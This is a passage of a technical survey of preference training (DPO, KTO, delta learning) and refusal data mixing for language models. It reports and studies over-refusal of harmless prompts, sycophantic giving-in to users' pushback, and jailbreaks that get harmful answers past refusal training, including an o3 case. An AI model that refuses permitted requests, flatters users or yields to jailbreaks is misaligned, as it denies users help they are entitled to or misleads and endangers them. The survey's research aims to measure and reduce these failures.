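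Both answers get the same weight, and the loss depends only on the gap between their shifts in log-probability. Suppose training takes the chosen answer's log-probability from −40 to −45 and the rejected answer's from −42 to −60. The shifts are −5 and −18, so the gap is 13. At $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to $-\log\sigma(1.3)$, or about 0.241, even though the chosen answer has become about 148 times less likely.

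In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. Over answers drawn from the reference model, the average shift in log-probability equals $-\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, which is negative whenever the trained model differs from the reference. If SFT has already taught the model to write answers like the chosen ones, their log-probabilities will tend to fall too. *MaPPO* (2025) credits this argument to later work by Rafailov and colleagues. The drop needn't matter if the lost probability goes to other answers that are just as good.

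### Where the probability can go

To keep the test as simple as they could, Razin and colleagues took prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, used SFT to teach it the chosen one-word reply, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs, each with a different prompt.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen word | Words that gained |
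|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | "no", but also "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |

In the first row, the model still outputs "yes", but with different capitalization or a leading space. The other rows are worse because some of the probability moved to words that mean the opposite of the chosen one.

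To pick its next token, a model summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and scores each token by how well the token's own list matches the embedding. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the embedding in the direction given by subtracting the list for "Never" from the list for "No", which cancels out whatever the two lists have in common.

Suppose each list is a single number for how negative the word is, with 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives −1, so training moves the hidden embedding away from negation. A step of size one lowers the score of "No" by 2 and of "Never" by 3, and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. If "No" started at 85%, "Never" at 10% and "Yes" at 5%, "No" drops to 23.5% and "Never" to 1%, while "Yes" climbs to 75.5%. The loss has still fallen, because "No" is now 23 times as likely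 as "Never", up from 8.5 times. Real embeddings have thousands of numbers, and training changes the tokens' lists as well, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same effect can occur in real models.

For longer answers they derive a similarity score, CHES, from the sums $H_c$ and $H_r$ of the hidden embeddings over each answer's tokens:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

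A higher score predicts more displacement. In a test of three models trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs picked by score, displacement followed the predicted order exactly. Chosen answers lost the most probability in the highest-scoring group and gained some in the lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses, so two answers with very different wording can still cause displacement.

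### Training to refuse that reduced refusals

Their most important experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model marked which answers were refusals. If only one of the two was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. Otherwise, a reward model picked between them.

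Refusal rates fell after DPO on this dataset, even though the refusal was the chosen answer in every pair where only one answer refused, a label balance of 100%. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, so the "No over Never" problem appeared in full-length answers. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and harmful answers became more likely. Training on only the pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training on only the pairs with two non-refusals. These pairs had the largest effect on the refusal rate, although under the earlier idealised account a pair whose answers don't differ in a feature has no effect on that feature.

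Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised refusals instead. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but beyond that refusals fell again. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answers also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less. The models were small and trained only on unsafe requests, and Razin and colleagues point out that DPO on broad mixtures often improves chat models. The experiment didn't measure how much displacement affects refusals in a mixed dataset.

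### Pushing down answers the model would never give

Later work has focused on the push against the rejected answer. Lowering one option's score in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, raises the other scores in proportion to how likely they already are. Suppose a model answers the hot dog question with "it depends" 60% of the time, a plain "yes" 30%, a joke 9% and an insult 1%. One full-size step against the insult alone changes these probabilities to about 68%, 25%, 6% and 0.2%. The insult could lose at most one percentage point, so most of the gain for "it depends" came from the plain "yes" and the joke.

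In a single choice between four options, if "yes" were the chosen answer, the upward push would more than make up for this. In long answers, the two pushes act on different tokens in different contexts, so they may not offset each other. Ren and Sutherland named the result the squeezing effect, and *MaPPO* describes it as draining probability from every response except the most confident one. According to *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), lowering a rejected answer's probability is generally useful and becomes destructive only once that answer is already very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that squeezing gets worse as training goes on because the rejected answers become less and less likely.

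Training can make an unwanted answer more likely even when the chosen answer's probability also rises. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a run in which chosen answers became more likely and rejected ones less likely, as intended, but a third, unwanted answer that was already likely after SFT also gained probability. A developer who adds obviously terrible rejected answers may therefore be reinforcing whatever the model already does most often.

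Once displacement starts under DPO, it tends to continue. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) compared DPO with a modified loss for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts. Under DPO, 99.99% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass over the data lost more in the second, compared with 10.91% under the modified loss. The root cause is less settled. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO's failure to account for answers outside the preference pairs, which would make squeezing a symptom.

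### Good chosen answers or a clear difference

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen answer matters far more than that of the rejected answer, despite the damage a rejected answer can do. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, used a reward model to rank five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and varied either the chosen or the rejected answer while keeping the other fixed. The scores below are from a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval, on which the starting model scored 12.7.

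| Chosen | Rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected answer moved the score by about 3 points, while changing the chosen answer moved it by almost 11. Changing the chosen answer also widened the quality gap between the two, so Pan and colleagues tested the effects separately. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers stayed the same.

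Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that the difference between the two answers in a pair can improve a model even when both are worse than what it already writes. In their clearest demonstration, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels gave 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings gave 6.1.

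No answer in the data had more than three headings, so the model cannot have copied such heavy use of them. It learned a direction, "more headings", and went beyond the range in the data. This is probably the most important result in the dispute for anyone interested in a model's character, because a mild difference in the data produced a very strong trait.

The hypothesis also holds for general skill. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. Tülu's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o's judgments, gave 63.0. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers improved results only until the gap reached about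 0.55 points on a five-point scale, as rated by GPT-4o.

Much of the conflict disappears when the two sets of results are compared closely. Geng and colleagues also found that chosen quality matters, up to about the level of the model being trained. Pan and colleagues accept that identical answers teach nothing, and found little benefit in widening a gap that was already adequate. But Pan and colleagues also argue that the chosen answers effectively set a ceiling, and the headings experiment shows that this is not true in general. Nor does their own formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss imply it:

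$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. Suppose answers differ only in whether they contain praise, which appears in 30% of chosen answers, 10% of rejected ones and 20% of the reference model's. Even at $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a praise rate of 49%, well above the 30% in the chosen answers. The ceiling holds exactly only when $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model.

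Both teams started from the same model. It scored 36.1 on AlpacaEval with Geng and colleagues' best small-model pairs, and about the same with Pan and colleagues' best-over-worst pairs. The prompts differed, so this is a loose comparison, but it suggests that excellent chosen answers are only one way to get a good score.

A clear difference between chosen and rejected answers isn't always enough to improve a model. Training Tülu to prefer answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version made Tülu worse. Both the chosen and rejected answers became less probable during those runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that Tülu was learning to avoid answers better than its own, which would make this a case of harmful displacement.

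### From a pair of models to a trait

*Olmo 3* reports that more SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made its reasoning model worse. The same text was useful when the team turned to delta learning and made it the chosen answer in a pair, with a weaker model's answer as the rejected one.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how such pairs pass on sycophancy. They asked models factual questions, objected to the correct answers and counted how often the models gave in. Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. The SFT version of Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time. This rose to 35% after DPO on pairs that chose the larger Qwen's answers over the smaller one's, and fell to 0.6% when the labels were reversed. SFT on the chosen answers from the full Olmo 3 preference data produced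 less than half the increase that DPO did.

Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Larger models in these families tend to be more sycophantic, so that correlation could partly reflect size. Reversing the labels also reverses every other difference between the two Qwens. Still, the pattern fits the formula above, in which the trained model's rate depends on the ratio between the teachers' rates and the chosen teacher's rate alone predicts it poorly.

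Evidence is mixed on whether a single pair of models also teaches less skill. When Geng and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B-SFT on their small Qwen pairs, the results matched those from the OLMo 2 preference data (55.0 against 54.8). In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the original data raised the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 by 4.8 points, while fixed pairs left it 0.1 points worse on average. The model sizes, teacher pairs and benchmarks all differed, so it's unclear which explains the disagreement. Drawing answers from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most models tested.

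### Contrast, shared openings and the model's own answers

Most of these comparisons use a reward model or GPT-4o to rate the answers. In *A Systematic Examination of Preference Learning through the Lens of Instruction-Following*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) instead wrote 48,000 prompts, each with four to six constraints that a program can check, such as "exactly three exclamation marks", and scored each answer by the share of constraints it met. The model being trained wrote both answers in every pair.

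Pairs whose two answers differed widely in score worked better than pairs with close scores, though a mixture of the two was often best. The contrast between the chosen and rejected answers mattered more than how many constraints the chosen answer met, which favours Geng and colleagues' position. Models trained on moderately difficult prompts generalised better than those trained on very hard ones.

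Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of independently written answers with pairs that begin identically and then diverge, which they produced with a tree search. Shared openings gave small but consistent gains and made results more stable. The gradient may explain this, because the upward and downward pushes on the shared opening tokens are equal and cancel, so all the learning happens after the answers diverge. If two answers to the hot dog question both open with "Great question!" and then differ, the pair gives no direct push for or against the compliment.

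Pairs generated by the model itself reflect what it actually does, but the two answers in a pair tend to be alike. This is why so many of Razin and colleagues' pairs contained two refusals. When they trained instead on SORRY-Bench's reference pairs, which came from a variety of models and had human labels, the chosen answers became more likely and the refusal rate did not collapse. Answers from other models offer more contrast, but they also introduce those models' habits, and the rejected answers may already be so unlikely that lowering their probability further has little benefit.

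Replacing only some of the rejected answers with ones from the model itself seems to be a workable compromise. When Pan and colleagues did this with good chosen answers, a 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 and a 20% share raised it to 39.2, but truthfulness scores fell by about 2 points. With poor chosen answers, the AlpacaEval gain was only about 2 points.

If every rejected answer is freshly sampled from the current model, and $\beta$ is small enough to keep every pair's weight near 0.5, a DPO step is roughly an SFT step on the chosen answers plus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is because a model's probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over its own answers is zero, and the downward pushes on the rejected answers average out. In Pan and colleagues' test, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval,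 and plain SFT on the same chosen answers scored 35.8.

The same preference pairs can also have different effects depending on the starting model. Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, compared how often models wrote negatively about transgender and non-binary people with how often they did so about men and women. Applying DPO directly to the pretrained model narrowed the gap in three of four models, though only slightly in one. SFT followed by DPO on the same preference data widened it in three of four. For Pythia 6.9B, the gap was 11.3 points before this training, 8.0 after DPO alone and 15.5 after SFT and DPO.

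### Single answers marked good or bad

Some feedback doesn't come in pairs at all. Someone who presses a thumbs-up button in ChatGPT rates one answer without seeing another. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such data. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the two psychologists who found that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. The loss for one answer is

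$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_g\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(s(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if the answer is good}\\[4pt] \lambda_b\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-s(y))\big)\big] & \text{if the answer is bad}\end{cases}$$

The shift $s(y)$ is the same as in DPO. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model has moved overall from the reference model, using prompts paired with unrelated answers from the same batch. A good answer reduces the loss only if its shift exceeds $z_0$, so raising probabilities indiscriminately doesn't help.

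Unlike the numbers of chosen and rejected answers in a set of pairs, the numbers of good and bad answers, $n_g$ and $n_b$, can be very unequal, and the weights $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_b$ make up for it. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

$$1 \le \frac{\lambda_g n_g}{\lambda_b n_b} \le 1.5$$

With 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, setting $\lambda_g = 1$ means $\lambda_b$ should be between 6 and 9. At 9 the two groups have equal total weight, and at 6 the good answers have 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. The range comes from experiments, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad answers more weight where avoiding harm matters most, as with toxicity.

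In a test of the opposite imbalance, a Llama-7B model trained with 90% of the good answers removed and the weight $\lambda_g$ raised to 13.33 still beat one trained with DPO on the complete pairs. In another test, Mistral-7B was trained on only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. It won 63% of comparisons with the original example answers, against 60% for DPO. The weights do affect performance. Halving $\lambda_g$ on a dataset with equal numbers of good and bad answers cut a reasoning score from 52.6 to 30.5.

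These weights correct for unequal numbers of good and bad answers, but not for a feature that is more common in the good ones. Suppose 540 of the 900 good answers contain praise, and 30 of the 100 bad ones do. With $\lambda_b = 9$, answers with praise have a total weight of 540 in their favour and 270 against, while answers without it have 360 in their favour and 630 against, so the model would still learn to praise. *MR-Align* (2025) describes KTO as robust to label imbalance, which is fair for the number of good and bad labels but not for what the answers contain.

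KTO and DPO also give different weight to surprising labels. If a good answer's shift is far below the reference point, with $\beta(s(y)-z_0) = -5$, it has less than 3% of the influence under KTO that it would have at zero. A DPO pair that is wrong by the same margin has a weight of 0.99, close to the maximum. Mislabelled answers therefore tend to have little effect on KTO training, but the same can be true of correct answers that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for noisy or contradictory feedback, and DPO for preference pairs with little noise.

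Neither loss avoids the problem of uneven teachers. Blank and colleagues repeated their Olmo 3 training with KTO and five other losses that use both good and bad answers, and each produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

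## Balancing refusal and compliance

Researchers can vary the training data for refusal more easily than for any other trait, because they can sort prompts into harmful and harmless, and answers into refusals and compliance. For each kind of prompt, they can mark either kind of answer as good, by making it the example answer in instruction data or the chosen answer in preference data. This gives four combinations of prompt and answer.

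| Prompt | Refusal marked good | Compliance marked good |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful ("How do I break into a house?") | Teaches wanted refusals | Teaches help with harm |
| Harmless ("How do I kill weeds?") | Teaches over-refusal | Teaches ordinary helpfulness |

Most safety data falls in the top left cell, and a model can fit that data perfectly by refusing everything. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) trained five models on refusals alone. Within 30 training steps, all five refused more than 80% of harmless prompts. Mixing in ordinary instructions rules out blanket refusal, but a model can still learn to refuse whenever a prompt contains certain words.

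Suppose the word "kill" appears in 200 harmful prompts that the data answers with refusals, and in 5 harmless ones that it answers normally. A model that relied on that word alone would refuse about 98% of prompts containing it. Adding 20,000 recipes and algebra problems doesn't change this figure, because none of them contains the word. Adding 195 harmless prompts about killing weeds, time or a frozen computer program lowers it to 50%, so the model has to use the rest of the prompt to decide whether to refuse. Ordinary instruction data contains few harmless prompts of this kind.

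### Adding refusals to instruction data

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on how many refusals a model needs, adding 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 examples from Alpaca. The safety prompts came from people's attempts to provoke harmful answers, and GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, most of which were refusals. Trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or about 2% to 5% of the mixture, made its answers substantially less harmful and barely changed its scores on general benchmarks.

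When 2,000 safety examples made up 9% of the training mixture, the model wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts. The prompts came from an early version of XSTest, a benchmark of safe questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?", that resemble unsafe ones. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few such prompts. Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions also complied with harmful commands more often than models trained on examples phrased as commands.

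The amount of other data matters as much as the number of refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that the developers of a small Brazilian-Portuguese model increased their harmful prompts from 50 to 465 without adding general data, so the general share fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring the general share fixed most of the problem, and repeating examples of helping someone in a crisis fixed the rest. The developers measured over-refusal on only 34 prompts at this stage, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain. In a later scan with 184 prompts, over-refusal fell as the share of data other than refusals rose to 50%, then increased again at 60%. Wanted refusals had already begun to decline at 40%.

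The quality of the safety examples can reverse their effect. In *DataRx* (2026), researchers trained a Llama and a Qwen model on mathematics problems mixed with different amounts of safety data. A few examples from a dataset called Aegis greatly reduced harmful answers, although adding more sometimes increased them again. Adding more examples from another dataset, BeaverTails, made the models less safe. The researchers suspect the causes were noisy answers in BeaverTails and narrow coverage in their Aegis sample.

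Safety examples made up 12% of the Tülu 3 instruction data. *Tulu 3* reports that removing them lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 and left most other scores roughly the same. It also reports that contrastive prompts, which resemble requests the model should decline, helped prevent over-refusal, but it gives no figure for this.

*Olmo 3* reports that adding safety data to the reasoning model's base dataset raised the AlpacaEval score from 19.0 to 33.0 and lowered one coding score from 35.4 to 31.7. The AlpacaEval score most likely rose because refusals and safety advice are written as ordinary chat, which the base dataset lacked. The experiment didn't include a safety score, so it doesn't show how the added data affected refusals.

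### Filling the gap with look-alike prompts

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) reports the clearest test of what happens when a type of safety data is missing. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, from which they had removed refusals, plus different kinds of safety data. The full safety set had 50,000 examples of each of four types: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless look-alikes of each. Jailbreaks disguise a harmful request with a story, a role or false instructions.

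| Safety data added | Harmful jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak look-alikes refused | Harmless plain look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |

Training on harmful prompts alone protected best against jailbreaks, but the model then refused most harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. Adding harmless examples almost eliminated those refusals and increased successful jailbreaks by only 1.5 percentage points. Refusals of plainly worded harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones changed little in either case. The 300,000 general training examples probably included many plain questions on varied subjects but very few prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

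*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that 248 targeted harmless examples gave a much better balance between safety and over-refusal than about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca, which left the models refusing many harmless requests. The researchers went through the harmful training prompts, extracted the phrases that had come to trigger refusals, and built the 248 examples around them.

Adding harmless prompts to refusal training may reduce over-refusal on one subject without reducing it on others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained models to refuse certain political prompts, then added paired harmless prompts from near the refusal boundary. Over-refusal near that boundary fell by 48 percentage points in a Qwen model and 53 in an R1 model, while intended refusals fell by only 3 and 4 points. Scores on XSTest, a broader test of over-refusal, hardly changed.

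Developers can automatically generate harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) had a language model replace the dangerous phrase in a harmful prompt with an empty slot, translate the template, and fill the slot with either a harmful or a harmless phrase. A template such as "How do I hide [object] from my family?" could produce one prompt about a stolen gun and another about a birthday present. The method expanded 2,500 prompts to about 1.8 million in 44 languages. Human experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels they checked but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because prompts labeled harmless still sounded harmful. Some refusals that count as errors on this data may therefore be reasonable.

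### Helpful and harmless preference data

About 73% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is helpfulness data built from requests for assistance, and the rest is harmlessness data built from crowdworkers' attempts to provoke harmful answers.

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found that the helpful and harmless parts hardly overlap in subject. The helpful part covers cooking, history and holidays, while the harmless part covers digital piracy, alcohol, crime and slurs. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, and "old" and "young" in the helpful part. A model can therefore predict from a few words which kind of answer is labelled as preferred.

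Chehbouni and colleagues also read about 4,200 chosen answers, a tenth of those in the harmless part. Only 11.8% declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed, such as by writing nonsense, repeating the question or asking what the user meant. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were presumably chosen because the alternative was worse. Only one researcher read each answer, but the shares are too large for a few doubtful cases to matter.

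To see what models learn from this data, the team took three older models with little or no previous safety training and trained two copies of each, one on the helpful part and one on the full dataset. Each copy went through SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO. The table gives refusal rates on XSTest.

| Model | Helpful part: harmless prompts | Helpful part: harmful prompts | Full dataset: harmless prompts | Full dataset: harmful prompts |
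|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 0.1% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 1.4% | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 1.0% | 26.0% | 62.5% |

The models also became evasive. "Sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part, and the model often said it didn't understand the question. The team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the table counts some of these claims of confusion as refusals. Bianchi and colleagues saw similar replies from MPT-7B-Chat, a model trained partly on HH-RLHF. The models learned to give such replies because they are common among the dataset's chosen answers.

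Over-refusal varied greatly with the group a prompt mentioned. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of harmless prompts mentioning African Americans and 88% of those mentioning Hispanic people, compared with 30% for young people and 20% for older people. Removing every training prompt that contained any of 50 identity terms lowered GPT-2's over-refusal on XSTest from 33.7% to 23.2%. Removing these prompts helped OPT less and did not help Pythia. GPT-2's refusals of harmful prompts also fell, from 61.2% to 49.2%, so part of the improvement may come from a general decline in refusals.

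HH-RLHF gives each pair of responses a single label, so the numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs help determine how strongly a model weighs the two goals. PKU-SafeRLHF labels helpfulness and safety separately, which preserves both judgments even when they favor different responses. The goals don't conflict when a user asks for a muffin recipe, because refusing is less helpful and no safer than answering.

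Developers can then train two models, one that scores helpfulness, $r$, and one that scores harm, $c$. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, cite Safe RLHF, the method associated with this dataset, as an approach that treats safety as a cost with a constraint:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

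Training subtracts $\lambda c$ from the helpfulness score, where $c$ is the harm score. The developer sets a limit $d$ on average harm, and training raises the weight $\lambda$ while average harm is above $d$ and lowers it while it is below. But labeling answers for both helpfulness and harm does not make up for prompts the dataset lacks. PKU-SafeRLHF consists mainly of questions likely to draw harmful answers, so it may still teach a model little about harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

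### Changing what counts as a good answer

A developer can also keep the same prompts and change the answers. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares safety examples that contain only a refusal statement, only the reasons for declining, or both. Models trained on the reasons alone wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts than models trained on either alternative, at every size tested from 256 to 2,048 examples. This may be because a model easily learns to respond to a dangerous-sounding word with a stock apology, while a specific reason depends more on what the user asked.

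OpenAI went further with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show how this failed in OpenAI's o3. The model gave detailed electrical specifications for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise. It refused another prompt that asked for the same information but began by asking how to "light a pyrogen at a distance".

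The replacement, called safe completion, judges the answer instead of the request. In the SFT stage, the example answers respond fully, give general guidance without dangerous detail, or decline with a reason and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, two graders score each answer for helpfulness, $h$, and for safety, $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

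Suppose someone asks how car thieves work. Complete instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A broad overview with advice on protecting a car could score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. If the user states a plan to steal a particular car, the policy still calls for a refusal, but suggesting a lawful alternative gets a higher reward than a bare apology. Helpfulness in this scheme includes explaining a refusal well, so the model can get a high reward without complying.

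OpenAI tested the change from refusal training to safe completions on two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers, who did not see the company's safety policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers as clearly unsafe. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

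Automated graders rated the safe-completion model safer on ambiguous requests and more helpful on malicious ones, by more than one point out of four. Part of that helpfulness gain comes from the scoring rules, which give a bare refusal the lowest score. The model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity, though its unsafe answers tended to be less severe. GPT-5 improved on o3 by larger margins, but those two models differ in many other ways.

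*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in post-training from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. This makes counting refusals a poorer measure of safety. Even with the more conventional models that Zbib and colleagues tested, human annotators reviewed 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt and found only 25 of them harmful. The others were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections.

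### Whether a fixed ratio carries over

Published ratios differ widely. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a search over different amounts of data led to a mixture of 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 examples against over-refusal. Zbib and colleagues chose mixtures with 95% harmless examples and 5% refusals for four of their five models. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because Zbib and colleagues' harmless examples were ordinary instructions rather than examples targeting over-refusal. The trigger experiment suggests that one harmless example resembling a harmful request may reduce over-refusal as much as dozens of ordinary instructions.

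Models trained on similar shares of safety data can have very different safety scores. Safety prompts made up 4% of the instruction data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 and 5% for the Instruct version, but the models scored 65.8 and 89.5 on safety after supervised fine-tuning. Their training differed in much more than safety data, so the gap shows only that the share alone is a poor predictor of safety scores.

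Zbib and colleagues compared models more directly, using 12,077 human-written Arabic prompts. With 95% harmless examples, the model ALLaM refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and 17.7% of harmless ones. Another model, Fanar, refused 79.0% and 8.6%, and needed 20% refusals in its data to refuse about 90% of harmful prompts. ALLaM's over-refusal also fell with longer training, from 39.9% at step 50 to 19.5% at step 200 on a mixture with 30% refusals, while it still refused more than 92% of harmful prompts. The team did not equalise training across mixtures and warns against treating its ratios as transferable.

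The effects of preference data were no more predictable. The team followed SFT with DPO on 10,000 harmful prompts, where the chosen answer was a refusal, and 10,000 harmless prompts, where a helpful answer was chosen over a refusal. Refusal was therefore the chosen answer in half of all pairs. Qwen 7B's over-refusal fell from 18.6% to 13.7%, while Llama's rose from 22.0% to 31.3%. Refusals of harmful prompts moved in the same direction as over-refusal in both models, so Qwen became less cautious in general and Llama more cautious. Displacement, which made refusal training backfire in Razin and colleagues' experiments, could contribute to such differences. Chance could too, since two Llama runs on a related dataset, labelled as using different orders of examples, ended with over-refusal rates of 29.5% and 74.8%.

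Neuwinger and colleagues trained four chat models on the same safety data, first with SFT and then with DPO on each model's own answers. The table shows results on held-out prompts in many languages.

| Model | Harmful prompts answered: before, after SFT, after DPO | Harmless twins refused: before, after SFT, after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3%, 3.0%, 1.4% | 10.3%, 13.4%, 6.3% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3%, 3.0%, 1.3% | 23.2%, 13.5%, 6.0% |
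| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9%, 1.7%, 2.0% | 4.5%, 14.1%, 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5%, 4.3%, 2.9% | 2.7%, 28.4%, 19.8% |

After SFT, three of the models refused between 13% and 15% of the harmless twins, although their starting rates had ranged from 4.5% to 23.2%. For these three, the data seems to have set a new level of caution, so over-refusal rose or fell depending on where each model began. Olmo went well past that level, and the experiment doesn't show why.

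The choice of test can also reverse the conclusion. On OR-Bench, another set of supposedly harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, SFT lowered Olmo's refusal rate from 52.5% to 26.4%. A judge model rated about a fifth of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, but that doesn't explain why the refusal rate changed in the opposite direction.

Zbib and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of refusal in the model, deciding what share of harmful prompts it must refuse, and then searching for the mixture that meets this target with the least over-refusal. Among the mixtures they tried, raising the target from 90% to 95% increased over-refusal by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points, and no mixture got Fanar to 95%.

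## Flattery, length and overconfidence

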